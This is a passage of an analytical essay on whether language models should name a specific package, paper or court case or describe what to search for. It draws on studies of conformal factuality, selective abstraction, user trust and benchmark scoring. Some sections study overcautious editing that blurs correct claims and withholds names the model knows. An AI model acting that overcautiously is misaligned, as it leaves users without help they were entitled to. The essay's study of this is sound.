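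Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, control the error rate by splitting an answer into claims and deleting the least certain ones. They set the cut-off using questions with known answers, so that the remaining text is entirely correct with a probability the developer chooses. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) points out that this method assumes a text is correct whenever each of its claims is. A recommendation can break that assumption. "Your well logs are LAS files" and "laspy reads LAS files" are both true, but together they would send the borehole user to the wrong package.

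*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) combines a guarantee with less specific answers. It treats a vague answer as a set of precise ones. "A coastal city" stands for New York, Los Angeles and many others, and "I don't know" stands for every possible answer.

Their program asks a model the same question 100 times and groups the answers by meaning. It starts a set with the most common answer, then adds others, closest in meaning first. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, the program adds 2019 before 2016, because neighbouring years are easier to describe together. As the set grows, another model writes a claim that fits the answers in the set and none of the others. When the question was where the singer Pepi Litman was born, the most common answer, Kyiv, was wrong, and so was "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern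 Ukraine". After the set grew again, the claim covered all of Ukraine and was correct.

The developer still has to decide what share of the 100 answers the set should cover. Jiang and colleagues try different shares on questions with known answers, and keep those for which a statistical test shows that the error rate is below a chosen limit. With high probability, the limit then holds for new questions from the same mix. A developer who used general-knowledge questions would have no guarantee for questions about Python packages. The limit applies to the average over many answers, so any one answer can still be wrong.

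This kind of guarantee can be weaker than it sounds. Jiang and colleagues tested a small Llama model on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, at accuracy levels from 5% to 45%, all far below the 80% needed for the library suggestion. The guarantee also depends on what the grader accepts, and under the grading instructions, "Somebody wrote it" is an acceptable answer to who wrote *The Great Gatsby*.

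*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method, compositional selective specificity. For each claim, a program can keep the original, replace it with one coarser version, or leave it out. To decide, the program estimates how well the available evidence supports each version, and applies one threshold to the original and another to the coarser version.

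To compare ways of editing, they award 1 point for a supported original claim, 0.6 for a supported coarser one and nothing for an omission, and deduct 1 point for any unsupported claim. These are their results for 11,705 claims from GPT-5.4's answers to 2,280 prompts:

| Editing | Claims left | Share supported | Points per original claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11,705 | 92.3% | 0.846 |
| Withhold whole answers | 7,365 | 98.3% | 0.607 |
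| Delete doubtful claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 0.902 |
| Coarser versions, fixed thresholds | 10,948 | 99.3% | 0.852 |
| Coarser versions, tuned thresholds | 11,085 | 98.7% | 0.913 |

Deleting doubtful claims produced most of the improvement. It removed 882 claims. The method with tuned thresholds kept about 260 of those by making them less specific, which added only 0.011 points.

The ranking depends on how many points each outcome is worth. A correct original claim scores 0.4 points more than a coarser claim that is certain to be true, and a wrong one scores 1.6 points less, so the threshold for keeping the original is a 1.6/2, or 0.80, probability that it is right. That happens to match the library suggestion, but it is much too low for the court filing. If the penalty for an unsupported claim were 11 points instead of 1, the fixed thresholds would score higher than the tuned ones, although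 a developer would then tune the thresholds differently.

### Why a coarser name is often useless

None of these measurements involved recommending a package or a paper, and names cause problems that dates don't.

Selective Abstraction instructs the model to change only the fact in each claim, never the thing the claim is about. This worked for the sentence about grain size because the paper title in it was real. If the model had invented the title, the editing could have removed the wrong details and left the title in place.

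Goren and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b to describe social media in 2035, and the model made up a service called EchoPulse. At a threshold of 50, the edited text was much vaguer about what EchoPulse would do but kept the name, which disappeared only at 80. Making up names was part of that task, but a reference to an invented paper could survive editing in the same way.

Replacing a name with a vaguer term may leave the reader unable to find the thing. The biography of Cukor credited him with directing Ingrid Bergman in *The Light of St. Mary*, a film he never made. At a threshold of 75, the edited version mentioned only "another film". That is true, since Cukor directed Bergman in *Gaslight*, but it doesn't help someone who wants to watch it. A model that couldn't recall the title could have written "the 1944 thriller in which a husband makes his wife doubt her own sanity", which the reader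 could use to search for the film.

The other studies had the same difficulty. In Yona and colleagues' data, the less specific answers for the playwright Elmer Rice are "an American playwright" and "a playwright". When Jiang and colleagues simply told a model to be less specific, it tended to replace names with "someone" or "something". Their own rewriting method also produced some useless claims, such as that a cricketer's number of one-day internationals "is a positive integer".

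For the borehole request, the next more general description after "lasio" is "a package that reads well logs", which only repeats the question. The formula for information doesn't reflect this because it leaves out what the user already knows. If a registry lists 700,000 packages and ten of them read well logs, then by that formula "reads well logs" contains 83% as much information as the exact name, although it tells the user nothing new.

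A more useful test comes from Yona and colleagues, who call an answer trivial if someone could have given it without knowing whom or what the question was about. "A music label" is a trivial answer to "What music label is Sarah Buxton represented by?" By a similar test, a description given as a recommendation is trivial if the user could have written it before asking.

Selective Abstraction can't add the missing information, because new facts can't be added in its last step. A good description of a package includes what it has to do, what would rule a candidate out, and which words to search for. The search terms are often the most valuable part, since people new to a field may not know what specialists call the thing they want. For example, a search for "Log ASCII Standard" should find mostly well logs, while a search for "LAS" also returns results about lidar.

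### Describing a need or asserting a source

A vague statement can also be more misleading than a wrong name. Compare these two sentences:

- "Look for a randomised trial of melatonin in night-shift workers."
- "Studies have shown that melatonin helps night-shift workers sleep."

"Look for a randomised trial" describes what is needed. If nobody has run such a trial, the user loses a few minutes on a search that finds nothing. A model that writes "Studies have shown" claims that at least two studies exist and that they reached a particular result.

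The claim that a suitable study exists is harder to disprove than an invented title, because the user has to look for any study that fits, and not finding one proves little. Suppose the claim is 70% likely to be true, and a quick search finds a suitable study half the time when there is one. If the search finds nothing, the claim is still about 54% likely to be true (0.35/0.65), so the user may well go on believing it.

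Making a claim less specific can turn an invented source into an assertion of this kind. Suppose a model invents a study and then writes coarser and coarser versions of the claim:

1. "A 2019 trial of 212 nurses found that melatonin added 40 minutes of sleep."
2. "A 2019 trial found that melatonin helped nurses sleep longer."
3. "A trial found that melatonin helps shift workers sleep."
4. "Research suggests that melatonin helps shift workers sleep."

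Each version is more likely to be true than the one before, so the confidence scores should rise, but each also gives the user less to check. A user could search for a 2019 trial of 212 nurses and begin to doubt that it exists if they found nothing, but "research suggests" gives them no particular study to look for. Huang and colleagues warn that vagueness can make a weak system look trustworthy.

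If the model doubts that the source exists, it should describe what to look for rather than make the claim vaguer. "Look for the trial that showed melatonin works" still implies that there is one. Changing "the trial that showed" to "a trial showing" fixes this, but it encourages the user to search for favourable results and miss the others. It's safer to give the treatment, the group of people and the type of study, and leave out the result. If the model has no idea whether anyone has done the research, it should say so, so that the user knows when to give up.

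A model that writes "Courts have consistently held" or "experts recommend" can also be claiming that sources exist without naming them. These phrases are fine when the model has good grounds for them. For example, telling the borehole user that suitable packages exist makes the search seem worthwhile. A model can also write "There have been trials of this, but I don't remember what they found" if it has good reason to believe that trials took place.

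### Wording that helps the user find the thing

The best wording depends on which parts of the answer the model is sure of. Here are some examples:

| What the model is sure of | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of thing the user needs, but not a name | "There are specialised Python tools for geological data." | "Search PyPI for 'Log ASCII Standard'. Choose a package that reads the version given on the VERS line near the top of your files, and skip any that are for lidar." |
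| The name, but not all the details | "In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided on 14 June 2023, the judge fined the lawyers $10,000." | "In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined the lawyers after they cited cases that didn't exist." |
| A well-known work, but not the latest research | "The most important recent paper is…", followed by a guess | "Start with Goldsmith and Koriat's work on 'grain size' in memory. Find it on Google Scholar, click 'Cited by' and limit the results to recent years." |
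| Only that a name is likely | "I think it's lasio, but I'm not certain." | "It may be called lasio, but I'm not sure of the name. Before you install it, check that its PyPI page mentions well logs. If the page is about lidar, it's the wrong package." |

The true statement "There are specialised Python tools" doesn't help the user find one. The new version gives them a search phrase and two ways to reject a candidate. It also points them to the VERS line in their own files, which the model can't see. If they don't know which kind of LAS file they have, they can open one in a text editor, since only a well log is readable text.

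The original sentence about *Mata* got the date and the fine wrong. The judge issued the decision on 22 June, and the fine was $5,000. Leaving them out made the sentence correct without making the case any harder to find. But if the user had asked how much the fine was, leaving out the amount without comment would have been evasive. In that case, the model should say that it isn't sure of the figure and suggest checking the decision.

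A well-known starting point is especially useful for recent research, which models are worst at recalling. The model gives an older name that it can recall reliably, and the user can use it to find newer ones in a database. This also gives less famous researchers a better chance of being found than a list from the model's memory would. The model has to be very confident in the starting point, though, because the rest of the search depends on it. The starting point can also be an organisation, such as the Canadian Well Logging Society for questions about the LAS format.

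When a model says it is unsure of a name, it should also explain what the doubt is about and how to resolve it. "I think" does neither, and it doesn't reliably show how doubtful the model is. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) found only a moderate correlation between how uncertain a model sounds and its uncertainty as measured from the meaning of its answers. Giving the user a specific way to check the name helps whether the name is 50% or 95% likely to be right.

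The user also has to be able to carry out the check. For someone representing themselves in court, the court's website or a free database is a better suggestion than Westlaw. If there is room, the model can add a search phrase to use if the name is wrong, so the user doesn't have to ask again.

### Describing what the model already knows

A model can also be too cautious about giving a name. Suppose a user asks which Python library to use for large arrays of numbers, and the model is 99.9% sure of NumPy. "Look for a widely used, well-documented package for array computing" is accurate, but the user then has to search for a name the model could have given. With the earlier figures for a library suggestion, the name is worth 9.95 minutes more than the description.

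Huang and colleagues' smaller test on 757 claims shows how much detail an overcautious threshold can remove. These counts follow from their published totals:

| Thresholds | Claims kept as written | Claims made coarser | Claims omitted | Unsupported claims left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 35 | 686 | 36 | 3 |
| Tuned | 695 | 29 | 33 | 5 |

Compared with the tuned thresholds, the fixed thresholds made 657 more claims less specific and left only two fewer unsupported claims in the text. That could be worthwhile if each error might injure someone, but not for most requests.

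The better a model's first answer is, the less it gains from this kind of editing. Goren and colleagues had other language models judge whether the original answer or the one edited by Selective Abstraction was more useful. For GPT-5.2, the judges preferred the original in 12 of 20 comparisons and the edited version in 3, and called the rest ties. For the other four models, they preferred the edited version 55 times and the original 9 times. In many of the comparisons GPT-5.2's edited answers lost, the two versions were about equally accurate, so the editing had mostly removed good information. Twenty comparisons is a small sample. People may also react differently from models, although a person who judged 30 of the pairs agreed with the majority of the model judges on 25.

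Users are less likely to complain about a needless description than about a wrong name, because they can't tell that the model could have named the thing. A developer who counts only wrong names would miss the needless descriptions.

A model that can't reliably name one tool should still name the others it knows. If the borehole user also wants to analyse the data, the model can confidently recommend pandas, the standard Python library for tables, even if it can't reliably name the LAS reader. It could answer, "Use pandas for the analysis. To load the files, search PyPI for a package that reads Log ASCII Standard and can export to pandas."

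## Allowing for what users prefer

Someone who asks for a package usually wants the name of one, and even a well-written description of what they need may annoy them. But if a developer builds the model to give the answers people say they like, those may not be the answers that leave them better off, because people can like an answer that misleads them or dislike one that helps.

### Why a precise wrong estimate can beat a broad right one

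Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, ran three studies in which people ranked estimates of quantities by preference. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes one of the questions, about the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987. The researchers told people that the right number was 159 and asked them to compare the estimates "140–150" and "50–300". Ninety percent said the first estimate was better, although only the second contains 159.

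In the researchers' model, people add up two penalties. One is for error, measured against the precision that the estimate claims:

|*t* − *m*| / *g*

Here *t* is the true number, *m* is the middle of the range and *g* is its width. The middle of "140–150" is 14 away from the true number and the range is 10 wide, so its error is 1.4. The error for "50–300" is only 0.06. The other penalty, for being uninformative, grows with the width of the range.

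Suppose the second penalty is α times the natural logarithm of *g*, where α is how much the listener cares about informativeness. The total penalties are then 1.4 + 2.3α for the narrow range and 0.06 + 5.5α for the broad one, so the narrow range has the lower total if α is above about 0.4.

Precision can also count against an estimate. The midpoints of "120–140" and "130–132" both miss 159 by nearly 30, but that error is about 1.5 times the width of the first range and 14 times the width of the second. With the same penalty for width, the second would score better only if α were above 5. A precise wrong estimate therefore scores better than a broad correct one only when its error is small relative to its width.

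Yaniv and Foster suggest that the same trade-off applies to judgments such as diagnosis, but it applies poorly to names, because a nearly correct name can refer to a different thing. Someone who believes that the UN had 145 members is roughly right, but someone who installs laspy when they needed las-py has the wrong library.

### Wrong answers and refusals

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, compared right answers, wrong answers and refusals. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produce a right and a wrong answer to each of 36 general-knowledge questions. Then 599 people in the United States each rated the responses to 18 of the questions. One group saw nine right answers and nine wrong ones. For the other groups, two or four of the 18 responses were refusals. Some of these groups saw only "I'm unable to answer that question", while others also saw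 a short reason, such as that the AI had found conflicting information.

People were most satisfied with right answers, followed by wrong answers and then refusals. They did notice a difference in quality, since they rated the wrong answers about 0.8 points less accurate on a five-point scale. The published averages imply a satisfaction of roughly 3.8 for right answers and 3.0 for wrong ones. Refusals scored much lower:

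| | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Two refusals in 18 responses | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals in 18 responses | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason clearly helped when refusals were rare. The smaller gain in the second row was not statistically significant, so giving reasons probably can't make up for refusing too often.

A model that aimed only for high ratings on this scale would never refuse, however low its confidence, because even an answer that was certain to be wrong would score about 3.0, compared with 1.91 for the best kind of refusal.

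People who saw an AI refuse a few questions rated its other answers as no more accurate, and the AI as no more confident in them, than people who saw no refusals did. If the same holds for names, a model's earlier caution won't lead users to put more trust in the next name it gives.

But the five groups gave the system similar overall ratings despite the refusals, and two explained refusals lowered average satisfaction across all 18 responses only from 3.38 to 3.21. The exception was people who strongly dislike uncertainty, as measured by a short questionnaire, who rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did. They were also worse than other people at telling right answers from wrong ones, so giving them the answers they prefer would expose them to more errors that they don't notice.

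These refusals offered no help with the question. A description that tells the borehole user what to search for might do much better. The participants also hadn't chosen the questions and lost nothing if an answer was wrong.

In an earlier study, *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) showed people two ChatGPT responses about a recent event. They told them that in one, ChatGPT admitted it might not know the answer, and in the other, it gave false information. People chose the false response 70% of the time. This result is hard to interpret, because people have little use for an answer they know is false. They may have been judging the style.

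In a second version, participants had to judge whether a sentence in their chosen response was true, and had to wait 30 seconds if they were wrong. The share choosing the false response hardly changed, at 68%. However, the researchers had already told participants that this response was false, so the wait gave them little reason to avoid choosing it.

The wait seems to have mattered more in another pair of experiments. People chose between a plain ChatGPT response and the same response with true sentences in bold and false ones crossed out. They picked the plain version 60% of the time when they only had to choose, but 51% when they also had to judge a sentence. Several participants said the marked version made checking easier and the plain one looked neater.

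### Making the doubtful parts vague

A model can often withhold a doubtful detail without refusing the whole request. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, tested this with ChatGPT-written biographies in which 43% of the facts were wrong. They asked 148 colleagues at their company to imagine they were journalists. Each read four biographies in one of five versions. In the vague version, for example, "before moving to Paris in 1950" became "before moving to another country in the 1950s". After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and could open the person's Wikipedia page to check.

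| Version | Trust in the system (1–5) | Perceived correctness (1–5) | Perceived completeness (1–5) | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.22 | 3.15 | 3.45 | 78% |
| Errors highlighted | 3.23 | 2.78 | 3.39 | 66% |
| Correct parts highlighted | 3.31 | 3.17 | 3.61 | 78% |
| Errors removed | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.07 | 86% |
| Errors made vague | 3.87 | 3.78 | 3.43 | 90% |

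Removing the errors or making them vague raised trust by 0.65 points over the original text, or about 0.8 of a standard deviation. After allowing for people's familiarity with AI and the share of errors in the biographies, the version they read accounted for about 14% of the variation in trust (partial η² = 0.14, 95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.24) and 20% of the variation in perceived correctness. People's wish to use the system rose from 2.26 with the original text to 2.83 and 2.90 with the two edited versions, but this wasn't statistically significant.

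None of the other quality ratings fell significantly either. But each group had only about 30 people, so the lower completeness score for the version with errors removed could be a real loss. In the last column, the bottom two versions beat the one with highlighted errors, but their lead over the original text wasn't significant.

The results show what a nearly perfect system could achieve. Human annotators had already found the errors, and the researchers corrected the vague wording by hand. A model that had to find its own errors would make some true details vague and leave some false ones in place. The participants also knew almost nothing about the people in the biographies, so they were unlikely to miss the details that the editing removed.

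Nahar and colleagues found that people dislike getting no answer, while Do and Geyer found that they don't mind losing some doubtful details. These findings are compatible, because a biography with a vague date still gives the reader an answer. Being able to check the text may also affect what people prefer. People who read the original text opened the Wikipedia page in 58% of tasks, so many could have seen the errors before they rated the system.

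In the borehole request, the name itself is the doubtful detail. Replacing it with something vaguer is closer to refusing than to editing a biography, unless the model adds something useful.

People don't seem to like vagueness for its own sake. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers to 100 research questions, one with a few specific claims and the other with many vague ones. Language model judges chose the vague answer much more often than people did. The scores from reward models, which rate answers during training, conflicted with the preference of the majority of people on more than half of the pairs. A developer who wants to know whether users will accept a description should therefore ask users, because a model judge may accept descriptions that users would find too vague.

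### What people do with a wrong answer

A wrong name would do less harm if users ignored it whenever they had doubts. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) suggests that they often don't. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Everyone could decline to answer. Some participants also had access to advice from an AI, chosen because it got these questions wrong almost every time.

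When no money was at stake, people declined to answer 17% to 44% of the questions without the AI, depending on the experiment, and 1% to 6% with it. With the AI, they answered more questions but got fewer right, 9.2% compared with 27.5%, so some must have given up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. In the experiment that measured confidence, it rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

In later experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. When a reminder of this appeared with every question, people with the AI asked for its advice less often and got 16% of the questions right instead of 11%. They also declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%, but people without the AI declined 41%. The pattern was similar when the advice appeared automatically.

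The experiments can't show how people treat an AI that is usually right, and relying on such an AI would often be sensible. Ten cents is also a small loss compared with a spoiled court filing. But a developer shouldn't assume that users who know something about the subject will catch wrong names. Someone who would otherwise have admitted they didn't know of a suitable package may install the one the model names.

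The wording of an answer gives users little warning that it is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40%), but 75% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge.

Clearer hedges can help people, even though they make a model less impressive. In 2024, Kim and colleagues tested answers that began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…". Do and Geyer report that people relied less on wrong answers and were better at judging what was correct. The hedges also lowered people's confidence in the model, according to Nahar and colleagues, so a developer who measured only confidence would have counted them as a failure.

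The same concern applies when the user supplies the wrong name. In an experiment described in *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), people rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's response to them. The responses varied in how directly they disagreed and whether they also included affirmation. Most forms of disagreement didn't reliably convey that the statement was inaccurate. If a user asks how to install a package that doesn't exist, the model should therefore start by saying that it doesn't exist, and either save any praise for the user's plan until later or leave it out.

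### Links and checking

Links also make people trust an answer more. In Li and Aral (2025), *Human Trust in AI Search*, a representative sample of 4,927 US adults rated search results on subjects such as inflation and vaccines. Adding references to AI-generated answers raised trust, and broken or invented references raised it as much as valid ones. Colouring the text to show the AI's level of certainty lowered trust, even when some of the colouring marked high certainty. So labelling every name with a confidence level could make users doubt the good names too, and it may be better to mark only the doubtful ones.

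Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, let 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions. The answers had no links, one link or five. Links raised trust even when the researchers had taken them at random from other people's questions, although relevant links raised it more. Five links raised trust no more than one did.

People used their mouse to check the links in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had links, or about 10%. They trusted those answers less, but the experiment can't show whether their distrust was a cause or a result of checking. In the study by Do and Geyer, most groups opened the link in more than half of the tasks. Those participants had to judge a statement about each biography, which gave them a reason to open the link.

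These rates matter when the model gives a name but marks it as unsure. With the earlier figures for the court filing, such a name is better than a description only if at least 86% of lawyers check it. Lawyers with a deadline are probably more careful than people trying out a chatbot, but the developer would need evidence that enough of them check to reach 86%.

### Names and descriptions have not had a direct test

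No published study seems to give people the same request and compare a specific artifact with a description of what they need. The closest evidence is a set of comments from a small experiment, Łajewska and Balog (2026), *Trust Me on This*. In 300 comparisons, 21 crowd workers said which of two answers to a question they trusted more. They chose the more reliable answer 84 times, and 165 times when they saw the same pairs again with notes about the sources or about what each answer left out.

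One worker said they preferred the less reliable answer because of its "practical, named resources". Łajewska and Balog also found that specific examples often made an answer seem more trustworthy, whether or not the examples were accurate. This fits the idea that people take a name as a sign of knowledge. But the answers differed in many ways, so the effect of the names alone is unknown.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run with software packages. Researchers could give programmers a task and randomly assign each of them a right name, a wrong name, a name marked as unsure, a useful description or "I don't know". They could ask for satisfaction ratings right after the programmers read the answer and again at the end of the task, and record what each programmer installed, whether it worked and how long the task took. Comparing the two ratings of the wrong name would show how much people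 still liked that answer after using it. The test would also need to include the right name, since a description could easily beat wrong names and still be worse than the mixture of right and wrong names that a real model gives.

### How far to follow the preference

One argument for giving people the names they want is that they know more about their own situation than the model does. A programmer may be able to test a doubtful package in a minute on a spare computer, and the model usually can't tell whether that's so. A description also leaves the user to find the specific thing, which some users can't do. If one model won't name anything, users may turn to another that names things more carelessly.

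This last risk is real, but it may be small if the model refuses only occasionally. In the study by Nahar and colleagues, occasional refusals hardly affected what most people thought of the system.

The opposing argument is that people express the preference too early. Yaniv and Foster point out that people often learn only later whether an answer was accurate. A user who rates "use laspy" highly before opening a file may want a package that works, and would withdraw the rating an hour later if laspy failed. On this view, describing the package serves what the user wants better than guessing a name.

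The evidence on whether people would change their minds is mixed. Having to judge sentences weakened the preference for unmarked errors in the study by Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues, and notes about quality made the workers in the study by Łajewska and Balog choose reliable answers more often. But people chose the narrow UN estimate when they already knew it was wrong, though they didn't have to use it for anything. Nobody in these studies installed the wrong package for their own project or cited a fake case in court, and experiences like these would best test the argument.

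Researchers who score models have to decide whether to rank a wrong answer above or below an abstention. For example, Ellinger and Groh rank it below, which is the reverse of the satisfaction ratings. Developers face the same decision when they use people's preferences to train a model.

The threshold rule can take the preference into account without letting it decide everything. Suppose a description annoys a user as much as losing *a* minutes. Describing is then worth −*a* instead of zero, and the threshold for giving a name becomes

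(*c* − *a*) / (*b* + *c*)

If *a* is five minutes, the threshold for the library suggestion falls from 0.80 to 0.70, which would change the answer to many requests. For the court filing, it falls only from 0.99 to 0.985. It would fall to 0.95 only if the lawyer minded getting a description as much as losing 40 minutes.

Users can accept a risk to themselves, but not for other people. In the court filing, most of the loss from a fake case falls on people other than the lawyer. If the lawyer asks for a best guess and the model ignores the lawyer's share of the loss, the threshold is still almost 0.99. For an accusation against a named person, the user's wish for a name should count for even less.

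The model should usually give a best guess at a package if someone asks outright for one, and say that it is a guess. But if a lawyer asks for a best guess at a case to cite, the model should still describe the kind of case needed rather than name one.

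## Training and scoring a model for the choice

Developers can't settle every request themselves, so they have to train a model to choose between a name and a description. What it learns depends on how they score its answers. Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other, including "I don't know", so guessing a name can raise the model's score but can't lower it.

Suppose two models can each correctly name 60 of 100 packages. For the other 40, one answers "I don't know" and scores 60. The other guesses, gets four more right and scores 64. A developer who chooses by score will pick the second model, even though it has given users 36 wrong names.

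Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten well-known benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, allows some credit, but an honest "I don't know" may still score lower there than a fair answer with invented facts. They argue that a few extra tests for hallucination can't outweigh this, and that the scoring of the main benchmarks needs to change.

### Confidence targets

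Under their proposal, each question comes with a confidence target, *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses

*t* / (1 − *t*)

With a target of 0.8, a wrong answer loses 0.8/0.2, or 4 points. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it is worth, on average,

*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4

This is above zero only when *p* is above 0.8. A model that is 70% sure loses half a point on average by answering, and one that is 90% sure gains half a point. The model that answered "I don't know" for 40 packages still scores 60, but the one that guessed now scores 64 − 144, or −80.

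This is the same rule as the threshold for giving a name, with the gain from a right answer set to 1. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and the court filing's 0.99 gives a penalty of 99. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but the formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues want the question to state the confidence target. Otherwise, a model can't tell whether being 70% sure is good enough, and no model will be best under every penalty unless it is always right. With the target stated, one model can answer more questions when the target is low and fewer when it is high. A tester can check this by asking the same questions with different targets and seeing whether the error rate falls as the target rises. Ideally, the penalty would match the harm a wrong answer does in real use, but they consider that impractical because the harm depends on the problem and the user.

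### Credit for a useful description

The scheme has no category for a description. "Search PyPI for 'Log ASCII Standard' and skip the lidar packages" contains no right or wrong name, so a grader would probably give it 0, the same as "I don't know". Training on those scores would not reward a model for writing good descriptions. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete, and mention hedging, leaving out details and asking questions as other ways to signal uncertainty.

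*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes an even stricter grader, used in a test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. An accurate answer at the wrong level of detail gets no credit. In one of the grader's examples, the right answer is NumPy version 1.5.0, and "1.5" is marked wrong, which loses a point. In another, the model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but suggests two philosophers, one of them correct, and this counts as no answer.

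A scorer could instead measure what a description is worth by giving it to people who then search. One group of searchers would get only the user's request, and another would get the request and the description. If a share *u* of the first group finds a suitable thing within ten minutes, and a share *w* of the second group does, the description earns

*k* · (*w* − *u*) / (1 − *u*)

The fraction is the share of failed searches that the description prevents. The factor *k* is below 1 because the user still has to search. Suppose 40% of people find a suitable LAS reader from the request alone (*u*) and 85% find one with the description (*w*). The fraction is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75, and if *k* is 0.4 the description scores 0.3 points. A description that led people to laspy would push *w* below *u* and lose points.

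Paying for descriptions also changes when a name is worth giving. If the description earns *d* and a wrong name loses *L*, the model should give the name when *p* is above

(*d* + *L*) / (1 + *L*)

With *d* at 0.3 and *L* at 4, the threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.86. A developer who wants to keep it at 0.80 can lower the penalty to 2.5. With that penalty, the threshold falls to about 0.71 when the model has nothing else useful to say and the alternative is worth 0. The threshold should be lower in this case, because an uncertain name is worth more to a user who would otherwise get no help.

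A grader that only checks whether a description is true would be easy to exploit. "Look for a well-maintained Python package with clear documentation" is safe advice for almost any Python request. If every true description earned 0.3 points, a model could score 30 out of 100 with such advice without knowing anything. In the first round of AA-Omniscience, Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest of 36 models, with 4.8. Even with 0.3 points for every question it got neither right nor wrong, it would have reached only about 15. Comparing the two groups of searchers removes this reward, because vague advice helps people no more than the request alone.

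A model could also disguise a name as a description. "The package whose name is 'las' followed by 'io'" is as risky as "lasio", so any description that picks out one thing should get the same penalty as a name if it is wrong. A list of ten guesses needs a similar rule. If a language model does the searching to save money, it may produce the name lasio from its training data without using the description, which is another reason to run the search with and without the description.

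### Training on what the model already knows

Standard fine-tuning uses complete answers, including facts that the model never learned, so it can teach a model to supply details whether or not it knows them. Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026), in *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, cut the training answers down to what the model can already get right:

1. The model drafts an answer after seeing four examples.
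2. A program splits the draft into separate facts or, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, into steps that build on each other.
3. A larger model compares each part with a reliable answer or a Wikipedia article.
4. The program deletes facts that are wrong. If the draft consists of steps, it removes everything from the first error onwards and writes "Unsure from here".
5. The developer fine-tunes the model on the edited answers.

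To make the model more cautious, the developer takes several drafts and edits one of the less accurate ones.

*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, a 2025 preprint, reports training Llama3-70B this way on biographies, mathematics, medicine and code. At the setting for the highest correctness, 87% of the facts and steps in the model's answers were correct, compared with 51% after standard fine-tuning. But its answers were only 53% as complete as those after standard fine-tuning, averaging 25% of a full answer.

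By these averages, for every 100 facts or steps that full answers would contain, standard fine-tuning gives roughly 47 right ones and 45 wrong ones, while HALT gives roughly 25 right and 4 wrong, so the user loses nearly half of the correct material. In a separate test, GPT-5 compared answers from a less cautious version of HALT with the base model's. It preferred HALT's biographies 66% of the time, but HALT's answers in the other three subjects only 42% to 45% of the time.

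Each package or paper in a recommended list would count as a separate fact, so the training answer would keep the real ones and drop the rest. The model would learn to give shorter lists, but not to tell the user what else to search for. A developer could change the fourth step to replace each wrong name with a description. The checker would then have to judge whether each name suits the request, because checking only that it exists would leave laspy in the training answers.

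Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested a version of HALT that keeps the doubtful parts and marks them as uncertain. This kept most of the completeness, and the unmarked parts were about as reliable as HALT's usual answers. The same approach might suit names that the user can easily check.

### Rewarding abstention

In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to a question, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. Suppose one answer is a wrong name and another is "I don't know". If the reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, both get −1, so training favors neither over the other.

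Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, give abstentions a reward of 0. "I don't know" then does better than a wrong answer but worse than a right one, so the model learns to abstain on questions it keeps getting wrong and to answer those it sometimes gets right. They trained Llama3.1-8B on one set of factual questions and tested it on four sets:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
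| From memory, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| From memory, two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| From memory, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| With retrieval, before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| With retrieval, two-way reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| With retrieval, three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The two-way reward almost eliminated abstention. With the three-way reward, the model gave 5.7 fewer right answers per 100 questions from memory and 7.8 fewer with retrieval. But for each right answer lost, it avoided more than seven wrong ones from memory and nearly four with retrieval. This makes the three-way reward better even for users who would lose little from a mistake.

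The reward for abstaining also sets a threshold. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an answer is worth 2*p* − 1 on average, so a model that gets 0 for abstaining should answer when *p* is above 0.50. Wei and colleagues tried three rewards on CRAG, the set of questions they had used for training, with retrieval:

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
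|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
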